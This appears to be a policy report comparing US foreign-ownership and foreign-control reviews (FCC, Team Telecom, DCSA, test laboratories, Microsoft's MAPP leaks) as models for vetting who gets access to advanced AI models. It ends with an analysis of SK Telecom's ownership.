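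China Telecom signed a letter of assurance in 2007. When the FCC revoked the company's licenses in October 2021, it found that the company had broken two of the letter's five promises. The breaches gave the FCC a separate reason to revoke the licenses and made it harder for the company to argue that a stricter agreement would work, since it had not kept a simple one.

The FCC said it could revoke a license without a breach, based on any facts that would have led it to refuse the original application. It rejected China Telecom's argument that only an egregious violation of a specific rule could justify revocation. On the FCC's view, a company that keeps all its promises can still lose its license if its home government becomes more dangerous.

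The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the revocation in December 2022. It found that the FCC had enough evidence of a security risk, and rejected the company's complaint that deciding the case on written submissions was unfair. The court also accepted that a company's honesty with agencies is relevant to whether it will follow their rules. Federal courts later upheld revocations against other Chinese-controlled carriers, including Pacific Networks and its subsidiary ComNet in 2023 and China Unicom in 2024.

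### Digitalsystem, a small private company

China Mobile and China Telecom were large state companies. In July 2026 the FCC refused a license to Digitalsystem Technology, a small IT company in Los Angeles. A Chinese citizen living in the United States owned 70 percent of it, and an American owned the rest.

The company protested that citizenship alone had never disqualified anyone. The FCC agreed in its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), but said citizenship was one of several relevant factors. It found that Chinese law let Beijing compel the majority owner to help its intelligence services even while the owner lived in California. Because that finding would apply to any Chinese citizen, the rest of the evidence had to distinguish this company, and the FCC pointed to its Hong Kong affiliate, its planned operations and its answers to the committee.

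The company's answers hurt its chances of a conditional license the most. According to the committee, Digitalsystem often claimed stronger security at first than it could support when officials asked follow-up questions. It also gave conflicting accounts of how it would handle wiretap orders. The company said it was small, had never been through such a review and had sometimes been imprecise. That may well be true, but officials would have had to rely on the same people to report breaches of an agreement.

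Digitalsystem offered an independent security chief, government inspections at any time and a ban on remote access from mainland China. It also promised to report any foreign government's request for US customer data within 15 days. The FCC replied that the company had not explained how it would reduce the risk from such a request. The other promises are similar to ones the agencies have accepted elsewhere, so the company might have done better by giving careful answers at the start.

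The company could read and answer most of the case against it. It had a month to respond to the committee's recommendation, and the FCC said the unclassified evidence alone was enough to support the refusal. The FCC also made its reasoning public, but blacked out many facts about the owners and the network. On the day it published the decision, the FCC (2026) added the company's international services to its Covered List of equipment and services that pose an unacceptable security risk.

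### New rules on foreign adversaries

Team Telecom reviews only the applications that the FCC refers to it. In January 2026 the FCC adopted a rule that covers many more companies. Holders of its most sensitive licenses, such as those for international service and undersea cables, will have to declare whether a foreign adversary owns or controls them or has jurisdiction over them. The Commerce Department keeps the list of adversaries, which includes China and Russia. Holders of a second group of licenses need to file only if the answer is yes. A third group, which includes amateur radio licenses, is exempt from the initial declarations.

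Under the FCC rule, an adversary investor with 10 percent or more of the equity or votes generally counts as having control. A company that disagrees must prove otherwise with "clear and convincing evidence". A company that declares adversary control must name everyone with at least 5 percent, draw a diagram of the ownership chain and report changes within 30 days. The FCC will publish a list of these companies.

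The 10 percent threshold is easier to apply than a search for actual control, but it will cover some passive investors. A dishonest company could also file a false declaration. If the FCC discovers the lie, it can act on the false declaration without proving that anyone intended to spy.

The rule took effect on June 9, but companies did not have to file declarations until the White House budget office finished reviewing the paperwork, according to Mondaq's *FCC Foreign Adversary Control Order Takes Effect June 9* (2026).

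The FCC may also close a gap in its earlier decisions. Companies automatically get permission to offer phone service within the United States, but in May 2026 the FCC proposed to end this for companies on the Covered List. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank that favors a hard line on China, wants the FCC to go further and argues that it can revoke listed companies' domestic permissions as a group (FDD 2026). This would be faster than reviewing each company separately. But the courts upheld the earlier revocations after the FCC had examined each company individually, and a group revocation would give the courts less evidence to consider.

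### Delays in harmless cases

Plotinsky reports that a 120-day review often takes six to eight months, because the 120 days don't start until the chair accepts the applicant's answers as complete. HWG predicted in 2020 that the deadlines would have little practical effect for this reason. In the Digitalsystem case, almost 18 months passed between the FCC's referral and the start of the secondary assessment. The company's changing answers probably explain some of that delay, but an applicant can't tell from the order how long the first stage will last.

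Companies with owners in friendly countries also have to wait for Team Telecom's review. In August 2026, T-Mobile, which has a German majority owner, wanted to buy half of a fiber-optic joint venture for $2 billion. Law360's *Team Telecom Probing T-Mobile's Plan To Buy Fiber Co. Stake* reported that the FCC would not decide until Team Telecom had finished. Officials have some reason to look closely, because T-Mobile was previously fined for breaking its CFIUS agreement.

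Plotinsky proposes two remedies, both modeled on CFIUS. One is a short form that the committee would answer within 30 days by approving the license, starting a full review or closing the case without taking a position. The other is to make some reviews voluntary. Undersea cables, networks serving military bases and investors from high-threat countries would still need a review. For the rest, the committee could check the FCC's list of applications and review any that concerned it.

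The short form would be easier to adopt because doubtful cases would still get a full review. Voluntary review is harder to reconcile with the committee's habit of attaching conditions to most licenses, including conditions unrelated to the foreign owner. If officials see each application as a chance to improve a company's security, they will not want to let many skip review. Plotinsky therefore suggests limiting the conditions to risks that the transaction creates.

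The FCC has so far tried to save time by getting better paperwork from applicants. Another order from January 2026 clarifies what wireless and broadcast companies must file when they seek approval for foreign owners. Its stated aim is "shorter processing times" (Reed, 2026, *FCC Reforms Foreign Ownership Rules and Filing Processes*). Clearer forms should reduce follow-up questions, but they don't limit how long the committee can spend asking them. CFIUS has 10 days to accept a final notice or send it back. If Team Telecom had a similar limit, an applicant would at least know when its 120 days had begun.

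## Ownership checks on defense contractors and test laboratories

An organization that asks to use an AI model usually has no investment deal or telecom license pending, so neither CFIUS nor Team Telecom would have a reason to look at its owners. Two other US schemes check an organization's owners because of what the organization will see or test. The Defense Department checks contractors that handle classified information, and the FCC checks laboratories that test phones, cameras and other electronics before the products go on sale in the US.

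### Foreign ownership, control or influence

A company needs its own security clearance, called a facility clearance, before it can work with classified information. The Defense Department's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) first checks the company for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). According to Cohen Seglias' *DoD Proposes Rule Expanding FOCI Review and Mitigation to Unclassified Contracts*, a contractor is under FOCI when a foreign interest can decide matters affecting its management or operations in a way that may create a risk. As with CFIUS, this power counts even if it is unused, and it doesn't have to come from owning shares. For example, a foreign bank might have such power if it could bankrupt the company by calling in a loan.

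The review starts with a questionnaire, Standard Form 328, which the company must keep up to date. The questions cover foreign shareholders, shares that a nominee holds for someone else, directors and senior managers who are not US citizens, foreigners' power to appoint directors, and the company's foreign contracts, debts and income. A company can answer "yes" without being disqualified, but it must explain the answer.

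*New DOD Rules on Contractor Reporting and Mitigating Foreign Ownership* lists the factors DCSA then weighs, including who the foreign interest is, which government it answers to, the record of compliance with US law, and how sensitive the information is. DCSA can also consider anything else that shows a foreigner could influence the company.

About 920 of roughly 13,129 cleared facilities, or 7 percent, operate under a foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI) plan, according to ISI's *What Every FSO and Executive Needs to Know About FOCI Compliance*. ISI is a consultancy that helps contractors follow FOCI rules.

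### The ladder of remedies

When the problem is something other than ownership, the company can often deal with the cause directly, for example by repaying a foreign loan or ending a contract. Under the rule in the eCFR, it can also give independent board members specific oversight duties or set up a special security committee of senior executives.

DCSA has five main remedies for foreign ownership. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation* explains that two suit minority stakes, usually of 5 percent or more, and three suit majority ownership or control. Under all five, the foreign owner must have no access to classified information.

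| Remedy | Foreign owner's position | What the owner keeps | What the owner gives up | Limits on what the firm can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to choose a director | Its shares and votes | Only access to classified information | None |
| Security control agreement | Can choose a director but doesn't control the firm | Its votes and a board seat | Any part in classified matters | None |
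| Special security agreement | Owns or controls the firm | Board seats and a say in ordinary business | Any part in classified matters | Yes, for the most sensitive categories |
| Proxy agreement | Owns or controls the firm | Its shares, the profits and a say in a few major decisions, such as a merger | Most of its voting rights and any part in running the firm | None |
| Voting trust | Owns or controls the firm | The profits and a say in the same few decisions | Legal title to the shares as well | None |

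A board resolution is mostly paperwork. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British national who owns 10 percent of the voting stock and can't appoint a director. According to ISI's *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs*, the board names the shareholder, describes the shares, acknowledges its security duties and certifies that its measures keep the shareholder from seeing classified information without permission. DCSA also has a stricter version, the special board resolution, which can add oversight duties and a security committee. ISI calls it the most common FOCI plan in use.

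If the British investor bought enough shares to choose a director but not enough to run the company, DCSA would want a security control agreement. ISI's *How FOCI Boards Work* says the board must then add at least one outside director who is a US citizen with a security clearance. The investor's own director can vote on a new factory but must stay out of classified work. DSS's older guidance, *Industrial Security*, also required a technology control plan for any company with foreign board members.

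If a foreign investor takes over the company and wants to help run it, the usual remedy is a special security agreement. According to the U.S. Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments*, this is the only remedy that limits what the company itself can see. For example, before the company can work with top secret information, the agency that needs the work may have to find that sharing the information would not harm national security.

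A proxy agreement or voting trust avoids these limits because the owner no longer runs the company. Government-approved US citizens vote the shares, as in the stricter CFIUS agreements, but here they also need security clearances and manage the business independently. The owner keeps legal title to the shares under a proxy agreement but transfers it to the trustees under a voting trust. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) called the milder remedies "mitigation" and classed these two separately as "negation".

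A foreign parent therefore has to choose between influence over its subsidiary and the subsidiary's access to the most sensitive work. A parent that wants to combine the subsidiary's products with its own might prefer a special security agreement and accept fewer contracts, while one that mainly wants the profits might prefer a proxy agreement.

The stricter remedies depend heavily on the people assigned to stand between the owner and the classified work. In one CFIUS case, the shareholders removed every independent director who was supposed to oversee them. DCSA can adapt its standard agreements to each company, so it could guard against such removals where the risk is high.

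### Extending the checks to unclassified work

A company can learn a great deal about military technology without seeing anything classified. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has historically not reviewed contractors for foreign ownership, control or influence if they do only unclassified work. Venable's *Foreign Owned Defense Firms Take Note* (2026) quotes the Defense Department as saying that foreign adversaries had exploited this gap to get sensitive information, intellectual property and critical technologies.

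On May 7, 2026, the department proposed a rule to close this gap. Companies with unclassified contracts or subcontracts worth more than $5 million would have to disclose their beneficial owners and any foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI), and accept remedies where needed (Holland & Knight, 2026). The rule would also cover some commercial contracts, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Proposed Rule Would Impose New FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026).

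*DOD Proposes Expanding FOCI Requirements to Cover Unclassified Contracts* (Raineri, 2026) reports that the rule could affect as many as 37,740 contractors and subcontractors, nearly three times the number of cleared facilities. If 7 percent of these companies needed a remedy, the same share as among cleared facilities today, DCSA would have to negotiate and supervise about 2,600 plans on top of its current 920. The increase could be smaller because some of the companies already have clearances, but the agency would still need more staff or quicker remedies.

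In the defense law for fiscal year 2020, Congress called for the change, and the department issued internal procedures for it in May 2024. The rule was still a proposal in July 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026). A Senate committee's defense bill would lower the threshold to $500,000 so that smaller contractors could not avoid disclosure. The lower threshold would cover more risky companies, but contract value is a poor guide to risk at any level. A company with a $300,000 contract to look for flaws in a weapon's software may learn more information useful to an enemy than one with a $10 million contract for uniforms.

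### The FCC's rule on test laboratories

Most devices that send radio signals need FCC approval before anyone can sell them in the United States. Laboratories measure the signals and write reports, which certification bodies review before approving the devices on the FCC's behalf. Accreditation bodies check that the laboratories are competent. Like the evaluators of an unreleased AI model, the laboratories handle a product before the public does, and others rely on their results.

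The FCC's order *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (May 2025) excludes any of these organizations if a "prohibited entity" directly or indirectly holds at least 10 percent of its shares or votes. Prohibited entities include foreign adversaries, such as the Chinese and Russian governments, and companies on several US government lists, including one of Chinese military companies and one of companies linked to forced labor. The rule applies wherever the laboratory is.

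The order also excludes laboratories and other organizations that a prohibited entity can direct or control in other ways, even if its stake in them is smaller. The FCC borrowed much of this test from CFIUS.

The organizations have three main duties:

- Within 30 days of the rule taking effect, they had to certify that no prohibited entity owned or controlled them. They must certify this again whenever they seek recognition.
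- Within 90 days, they had to report every owner with at least 5 percent, whatever its nationality. The FCC publishes this information.
- They must report relevant ownership changes within 30 days.

An organization that gives false information, or none, loses its recognition. The accreditation bodies don't have to investigate a laboratory's owners, but the FCC can hold the bodies responsible for what they knew or should have known.

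The gap between 5 and 10 percent lets the FCC look for investors who act together. Team Telecom's staff had earlier warned that several foreign investors with 9 percent each could gain control (six would hold 54 percent) without any of them reaching a 10 percent reporting threshold.

The FCC counted 706 organizations under the rule: 636 laboratories, 40 certification bodies and 30 accreditation bodies. It estimated that the paperwork would cost them at most $800,000 a year, or about $1,100 each. The estimate excludes the much larger cost to manufacturers of replacing a laboratory that loses recognition.

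### The evidence of risk

The Justice Department warned the FCC that a compromised laboratory could overlook faults or manipulate results, letting insecure devices onto the US market. A laboratory also sees designs from many companies, and a foreign government could learn more from all of them together than from any one.

A Chinese telecom industry association objected that laboratories don't modify products and so can't make them insecure. This doesn't answer the Justice Department's concern, since a laboratory can pass an insecure product without changing it. The association's stronger objection was that the system had worked without national security incidents. In its reply, the FCC called the rule a proactive measure and didn't cite an incident.

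A second FCC order, *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies* (2026), mentions reports that Chinese phone makers quickly imitated the iPhone X and its face recognition. This is a weak example of copying, because Apple had already released the phone by then and competitors could have bought one. The case for the rule rests mainly on what a laboratory could do for a government that controls it, much as the case against China Mobile did.

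### From a ban on owners to a ban on countries

By the end of April 2026, the FCC had withdrawn, denied or not renewed the recognition of 23 laboratories. They included UL-CCIC and TUV Rheinland/CCIC, joint ventures between Western testing companies and a Chinese state-owned inspection group.

This was less than 4 percent of the laboratories the FCC had counted, and most testing stayed in China. The FCC therefore began to favor laboratories in the United States and in countries that give US laboratories reciprocal treatment. New types of technology need an extra review, which typically takes two to six weeks. Devices from the favored laboratories now go into a faster queue.

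The April order also made laboratories and certification bodies disclose how many people work on FCC testing or certification and where they work. An accreditation body had pointed out that a laboratory's employees might do some of their work remotely from a foreign adversary's territory. The FCC asks only for business addresses, to protect employees' privacy. It also ordered its staff to combine the government lists into one to help certification bodies screen applicants.

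On October 29 the FCC went much further and voted that, from December 2028, it would exclude all laboratories and certification bodies in countries that deny reciprocal treatment, including China, according to *FCC bans Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (2026). Brendan Carr, the FCC's chairman, said that laboratories see confidential information "often months before the devices enter the market". He also said that 82 percent of electronics were tested in China in 2025 and only about 4 percent in the United States.

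In 2025 the FCC had declined to ban laboratories based on their location. It knew little about who owned them, and it doubted that such a ban would work as well as one based on ownership. Its 2026 argument was partly about trade. In an April statement, the FCC said that countries wanting recognition for their laboratories should sign an agreement, and that it hoped testing would return to the United States. These aims may be sensible, but they aren't evidence that a particular laboratory is dangerous.

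The FDD (2026) had urged the FCC to withdraw recognition from existing laboratories as well as refuse new ones. Six industry groups opposed a ban based only on location, warning in a letter that it would reduce testing capacity, delay new products, raise costs and invite retaliation against US companies (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *Don't Ban Test Labs in China, Tech Industry Says*). Trade groups had made a similar case a year earlier, saying that the ban would bring no "commensurate security benefits" (Dreid 2025, *Targeting 'Bad Labs' Based Only On Location Called Bad Idea*).

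These groups represent companies that would have to pay for the change, but the worry about capacity is reasonable. If the number of devices stays the same, laboratories outside China will have to do more than five times as much testing as they did in 2025. The FCC gave them about 26 months to prepare, and a telecom industry association had asked for at least 24 (TIA, 2026). The FCC had also considered charging an extra fee, perhaps $20,000, for devices tested in these countries, or auditing those devices more closely. Either would have discouraged companies from using Chinese laboratories but kept those laboratories available if others ran short of capacity.

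### Negotiated remedies or a fixed bar

The two schemes would treat the same shareholder differently. If a British investor held 12 percent of a defense contractor, DCSA would probably require a board resolution, but the FCC would only require a laboratory to disclose the same stake. If the shareholder were a Chinese military company, the FCC would exclude the laboratory, even if the investor had no board seat and never spoke to the managers. DCSA could also refuse the contractor, but it would first consider the investor, the information involved and the possible remedies.

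A trade group for testing companies had asked the FCC to adopt a rule closer to DCSA's approach, in which a 10 percent stake would trigger disclosure but not automatic exclusion. The FCC replied that it might then have to conduct "extensive, individualized reviews" and that companies would not know what to expect. With a fixed threshold, a laboratory can largely tell whether it qualifies by checking its shareholder list before it applies. If an investor holds 12 percent, it can also prevent the laboratory's exclusion by selling a quarter of its shares, as long as it has no other form of control. A contractor can't be sure which remedy DCSA will demand until the review is over.

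The FOCI remedies also depend on conditions that many laboratories don't meet. A cleared contractor is a US company, and its outside directors are US citizens whom the government has investigated. If the directors break the agreement, the company can lose its clearance and contracts. A laboratory in Shenzhen could appoint an American director, but its staff would still have to obey Chinese law. The FCC has had trouble serving legal papers on foreign companies that break its rules. However, a security agreement might work well for a laboratory in Ohio with a passive Chinese investor, but the FCC's rule doesn't allow such agreements.

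DCSA can also let a company do ordinary defense work without giving it access to the most sensitive information. A test laboratory's access is harder to limit because it has to handle the phones it tests.

How easily someone else can do the work matters too. When a foreign-owned company is the only maker of a part the Defense Department needs, months of negotiation can be worthwhile. Excluding 23 laboratories out of more than 600 did little harm to the supply of testing. Excluding a country that does 82 percent of the work does much more harm, and the benefit is less certain because the ban no longer depends on who owns the laboratory. An American-owned laboratory in China will lose its recognition, while a laboratory in Germany can keep it even if a Chinese state company owns 9 percent, as long as that company has no other way to control it.

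## Microsoft's early sharing of vulnerability details with security firms

Through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), Microsoft has since 2008 told selected security firms about flaws in its software before releasing the repairs. MAPP resembles Anthropic's Project Glasswing in that Microsoft picks the partners itself, about 100 of them, and gives them information that would also help an attacker, so that they can protect their customers sooner. The program has had several security incidents, whereas the FCC cited none when it restricted test laboratories. At least one MAPP partner broke its promise to keep the details secret.

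### What partners receive and when

Microsoft releases most of its security patches on the second Tuesday of each month. Attackers can compare the patched software with the old version to locate the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. According to Microsoft's *Vulnerability shielding*, a blog post from November 2026, 38 percent of critical exposures remain unpatched for more than five days. A security firm with advance notice can set its antivirus software or network filters to block attacks before customers install the patch.

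Partners receive technical details of each flaw and sometimes proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates an attack and lets a firm test whether its product stops it. To join, according to the program's current FAQ from Microsoft, a firm must:

- sign a nondisclosure agreement
- sell products or services that actively protect Microsoft's customers
- make nothing designed for attack, including penetration testing tools
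- write its own protections instead of relying on another firm's
- show that it can keep Microsoft's data safe until the patch is public
- disclose any obligation to report flaws to third parties

Microsoft's ban on attack tools is stricter than Anthropic's policy, which lets penetration testing firms apply for its Red Team tier. Microsoft is also more open about who its partners are. The data it shares is confidential, but it lists the partners on its website, so journalists have been able to look into their backgrounds.

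Partners must report to Microsoft 10 and 30 days after each release, and the second report must include data on the protections they deployed. Microsoft can use these reports to find firms that collect the information and do nothing with it. The reports are less useful for finding leaks, because a firm that passes the details to someone else can still protect its customers.

The program has four tiers:

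| Tier | Notice before the patch | Who it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Partners that a law or policy obliges to disclose flaws |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Partners with no such obligation, including new ones |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days | Experienced partners that share threat data with Microsoft |
| Validate | Not published | Invited partners that test Microsoft's guidance |

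The Validate tier probably gets information about two weeks before release. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) reported that a small group of vetted companies could get it that early. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys details of flaws from researchers and passes them to software makers, also said the first notice came 14 days before release, according to SC Media's *Microsoft SharePoint compromise pinned on potential leak*.

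### One proved leak and two suspected ones

Microsoft has publicly blamed a partner for a leak only once.

| | Windows, 2012 | Exchange, 2021 | SharePoint, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft told partners | Before the patch, date not published | February 23 | June 24, July 3 and July 7 |
| Patch | March 13 | March 2 | July 8 |
| First sign of trouble | Attack code online by March 15 | Attacks from early January, wider from about February 28 | Attacks from July 7 |
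| Public result | Microsoft removed one partner | No partner named | No partner named |

The 2012 flaw was in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely. An Italian researcher, Luigi Auriemma, had found it and sold it to the Zero Day Initiative. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the code that appeared on a Chinese website contained a packet of data Auriemma had written for that sale. The packet showed where the code originally came from, but not who leaked it, because the details had passed through the Zero Day Initiative and Microsoft to the partners, and any of them could have been the source of the leak. Suspicion first fell on Auriemma and the Zero Day Initiative, and both denied leaking the code (Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak*).

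In *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020*, Wee (2012) acknowledged on Microsoft's behalf that the code appeared to match what partners had received. Seven weeks later, Microsoft announced that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese network security company, had breached its nondisclosure agreement, and removed it from the program (Wee, 2012, *MAPP Update*). Microsoft would not explain how it had traced the leak, so outsiders cannot verify the finding, but it had little reason to invent one that embarrassed its own program. The damage was probably small, because the patch was already out and the code could crash a computer but not take it over.

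The evidence from 2021 is weaker. In February, Microsoft sent about 80 partners proof-of-concept code for flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Around five days later, a second wave of attacks began, using tools that several security firms thought resembled this code, according to SiliconANGLE (2021). But the first attackers had been active since early January, so they can't have learned of the flaws from Microsoft's February notice. Help Net Security's *As attacks on Exchange servers escalate, Microsoft investigates potential PoC exploit leak* suggests, among other explanations, that they may have sold their method or shared it with other groups. Microsoft looked into two Chinese partners, according to a Bloomberg report that The Wire China cites, but did not name them.

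The 2025 attacks hit SharePoint, which organizations use to store and share documents. Victims included hospitals and the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. Microsoft (2025) attributed the attacks to two Chinese state groups and a third group that it believed was based in China. China denied involvement. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported that the company was investigating its own early-warning program. A month later, Microsoft declined to give the investigation's status, according to Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*.

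The timing of the attacks is suspicious because they began on July 7, the day Microsoft sent partners the last of three notices. The notices went out 14 days, 5 days and 1 day before the patch, which matches the tiers. A partner that first heard on July 7 would have had only a few hours to pass on the details, and the attackers would have had to use them immediately. If a partner did leak, it was more likely one notified in June or on July 3. Microsoft knows which firms those were, but that information isn't public. Childs thought there had been a leak somewhere, partly because the attackers could also get around the patch released on July 8.

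Other explanations are possible. A researcher had demonstrated the weakness at a hacking contest in Berlin in May, so attackers knew that SharePoint was worth studying. Microsoft had also used staff in China to maintain SharePoint (BornCity's *Microsoft restricts China's early access via MAPPS to vulnerabilities*). The attackers may also have worked out the attack on their own. Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?* quotes Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable as noting that one researcher had reproduced the attack with help from Google's Gemini model. AI models have become much better at such work since then, so suspicious timing is weaker evidence of a leak than it was in 2012.

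Microsoft could give each partner a slightly different copy of the code, so that it could trace a published copy to its source. It may already do this, since it told Reuters that some of its precautions are confidential. But the method wouldn't work if a partner described the flaw to someone, for example over the phone, instead of passing on the code itself.

An AI developer has better evidence because it can log every request a partner sends. The logs help less once a partner has used the model to find a flaw and taken the result elsewhere. They also don't help if nobody checks who is using an account, as in the contractor incident of April 2026.

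### When the law requires a partner to tell the state

In July 2021, three Chinese government bodies issued rules requiring companies to report software flaws to the industry ministry within two days (The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules*). The rules took effect that September. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, still lists the deadline.

Accounts differ on how far the reporting duty extends. Temple-Raston (2024) describes it as covering any coding flaw and any business operating in China, which, taken literally, includes Microsoft. Mok (2021), in *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, summarizes it more narrowly, as covering flaws in a provider's own products. On that reading, an antivirus company in Beijing that learns of a SharePoint flaw from Microsoft might not have to report it. But the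 state has other ways to request such information, and Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* points to China's data security and intelligence laws.

Some partners also report software flaws to the Chinese government under separate arrangements. In 2025 The Wire China counted 19 Chinese companies in MAPP and found that 12 of them were official "technical support units" for a vulnerability database run by the Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service. Ten were in the top category, whose members submit at least 20 flaws a year, including at least three critical ones. This doesn't show that any of them submitted a flaw it had learned about from Microsoft.

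The reports seem to reach people who use them for attacks. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), written for Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, concluded that the ministry exploits flaws that companies submit to the government. Microsoft observed in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more previously unknown flaws after the rules took effect, though other causes could explain part of the increase.

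A partner under such a duty may be unable to keep its promise to Microsoft without breaking the law at home, depending partly on how early it learns of a flaw. A firm told 24 hours before the patch could wait until the patch is public and still meet a 48-hour deadline. With five days' notice, it would have to report the flaw about three days before customers could fix it. Short notice therefore lets a firm that wants to obey both rules do so, but it doesn't stop a firm from reporting at once.

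Checking who owns a partner would miss much of this problem. H3C, a network equipment maker in Hangzhou, is in the database's top category, although it is a joint venture between a Chinese company and the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise. A business in China must follow Chinese law even if it is wholly American-owned, so a vetting body has to ask where a partner operates and what the partner must tell the authorities there.

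An FCC-style ownership test would still have flagged another partner, Venustech. It is controlled by China Mobile, the state carrier that the FCC refused a license in 2019. Legendsec, also a partner, belongs to the security company Qi An Xin, which owns 13 percent of the hacking company i-Soon. MAPP's criteria cover what a partner makes and sells, and ownership reviews mostly cover who owns it, so both could miss a parent company's investment in a hacking company.

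### Giving some partners less

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) reported that in July 2025 Microsoft restricted what it shares with partners in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. These partners would no longer get proof-of-concept code. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's cybersecurity crackdown is here*, they would instead get a general written description when the patch is released, so they would have no head start.

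The current rules are slightly more generous. They limit affected partners to the Entry tier, which provides general information six hours ahead but no code. Either Microsoft later restored a little of the head start or the early report simplified the change. Under an older version of its FAQ, Microsoft let every new partner start with 24 hours' notice and did not ask about duties to report flaws.

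Microsoft had expelled Chinese partners before, including Huawei in 2019 and Qihoo 360 in 2020, after the US government put export controls on them. This time, most of the Chinese partners appear to have stayed. Microsoft still lists Alibaba, Baidu and Antiy Labs, among others, on the program's website.

The main advantage of giving a partner less information is that nobody has to prove the partner leaked. Microsoft removed DPTech after a seven-week investigation, but it never publicly identified a leaker in 2021 or 2025. If it could only expel firms, it would have had to choose between expelling them on suspicion and changing nothing. A rule based on legal duties also applies to partners regardless of their reputation, and it doesn't require Microsoft to accuse anyone of lying.

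Such a rule is unfair to companies that have never leaked anything. Mei Danowski, who writes about China's security industry, told The Wire China that Microsoft could reasonably choose established firms such as Venustech if they aren't on a sanctions list. The rule also leaves these firms' customers less protected, since a firm can do less with six hours' notice and a general description than with a day's notice and test code. Adam Kozy, a consultant on Chinese hacking, favored keeping Chinese partners because the US learns from them what China can do, though he thought nobody had supervised them closely enough. Sharing less with these partners still keeps some of that contact.

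The rule also depends on information from the partner. Microsoft can look up a country's laws, but it may not know about a private agreement to supply flaws to an intelligence service. Microsoft requires partners to disclose their obligations to third parties, including such agreements, so it could remove a firm for hiding one without having to trace a leak. A firm in a country with no reporting law can also receive an order that it isn't allowed to disclose.

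Withholding the code may offer less protection each year. Microsoft wrote in November 2026 that attackers can now turn a flaw into a working exploit within hours. Even a general description six hours before a patch could therefore be enough for a skilled team with a good model. An AI developer that wants to limit what it gives a partner should consider what the partner could rebuild from the material it does share. For example, a customer that gets only a finished patch from Mythos could study the patch to find the flaw it repairs.

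## Applying foreign-control review to model access

Companies and agencies that decide whom to trust with sensitive access differ most in how fast they act and whether they let the applicant respond.

| Scheme | What triggers a review | Who decides | Main evidence | Time | Possible conditions | Enforcement | Can the applicant answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's partner access | An application, or an invitation in early Glasswing | Anthropic, with the government for the top tier | Registries, certificates, the applicant's own statements | Two days to two weeks, no target for the top tier | Limits on users and uses | Monitoring, loss of access | It can reapply after seven days |
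| Outside evaluators | A developer wants a test | The developer | Expertise, independence, security | Case by case | Confidentiality, redactions, work on site | The contract | It can negotiate terms |
| Commerce's June 2026 order | A reported danger in a model | Commerce | Not disclosed | 90 minutes to comply | A license, a list of approved organizations | Threat of criminal charges | Only informally |
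| White House program | A model passes the classified threshold | The developer and the government | Criteria unpublished | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | Unpublished | No penalty in the order | No right to |
| CFIUS | A foreign investment | The committee or the president | Ownership filings, intelligence | 30 days for a short form, up to 120 for a full notice | Almost any limit it can check and enforce | Fines, forced sale | Yes, to unclassified evidence |
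| Team Telecom | A license application from a company with large foreign owners | The FCC, on the committee's advice | Standard questions, intelligence | 120 days, then another 90 | Letters of assurance, security agreements | Fines, loss of license | Yes, in writing and then in court |
| Contractor clearances | A company needs classified information | DCSA | A questionnaire on owners, debts and foreign income | Depends on the negotiation | Five main remedies | Loss of clearance and contracts | It can negotiate a remedy |
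| FCC laboratory rule | A laboratory seeks recognition | The FCC | Owners' names, government lists | Short, because the threshold is fixed | None | Loss of recognition | It can remove the disqualifying owner |
| Microsoft's MAPP | A security firm applies | Microsoft | Products, duties to report flaws | Unclear | Shorter notice, no attack code | Removal | Unclear |

The fastest decisions give the affected organizations the least chance to reply. Before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive argued in several calls with officials that the bypass of Fable 5's safeguards was narrow, according to a Politico story summarized in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). But the organizations that lost access to the models had no formal way to respond except by suing. Speed doesn't fully explain this, because an official who refuses an applicant within a day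 can still send the unclassified reason in writing and read the reply the next day.

### SK Telecom's owners

CFIUS looks at threat, vulnerability and consequence. The same three elements work for model access if the model takes the place of the US business. Vulnerability then depends on how much of the model the partner can access and how well the partner protects its accounts.

The threat depends first on who controls SK Telecom. Its annual report to US regulators for 2024 lists only two shareholders with more than 5 percent: SK Inc., the holding company of SK Group, with 30.6 percent, and South Korea's National Pension Service, with 8.8 percent. SK Telecom knew of nobody outside SK Group who could control it.

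One layer up in the ownership chain, SK Group chair Chey Tae-won and related parties held 25.5 percent of SK Inc. in September 2024, according to SK Inc.'s shareholder page. SK Inc. held another 24.8 percent as treasury stock, which carries no votes, so the Chey group had about 34 percent of the votes. Because many other shareholders don't attend meetings, the group cast about 46 percent of the votes on most items at the March 2024 annual meeting. It therefore probably controls SK Inc. in practice and has great influence over SK Telecom, although it receives only about a tenth of SK Telecom's profits (34 percent of SK Inc.'s 30.8 percent share).

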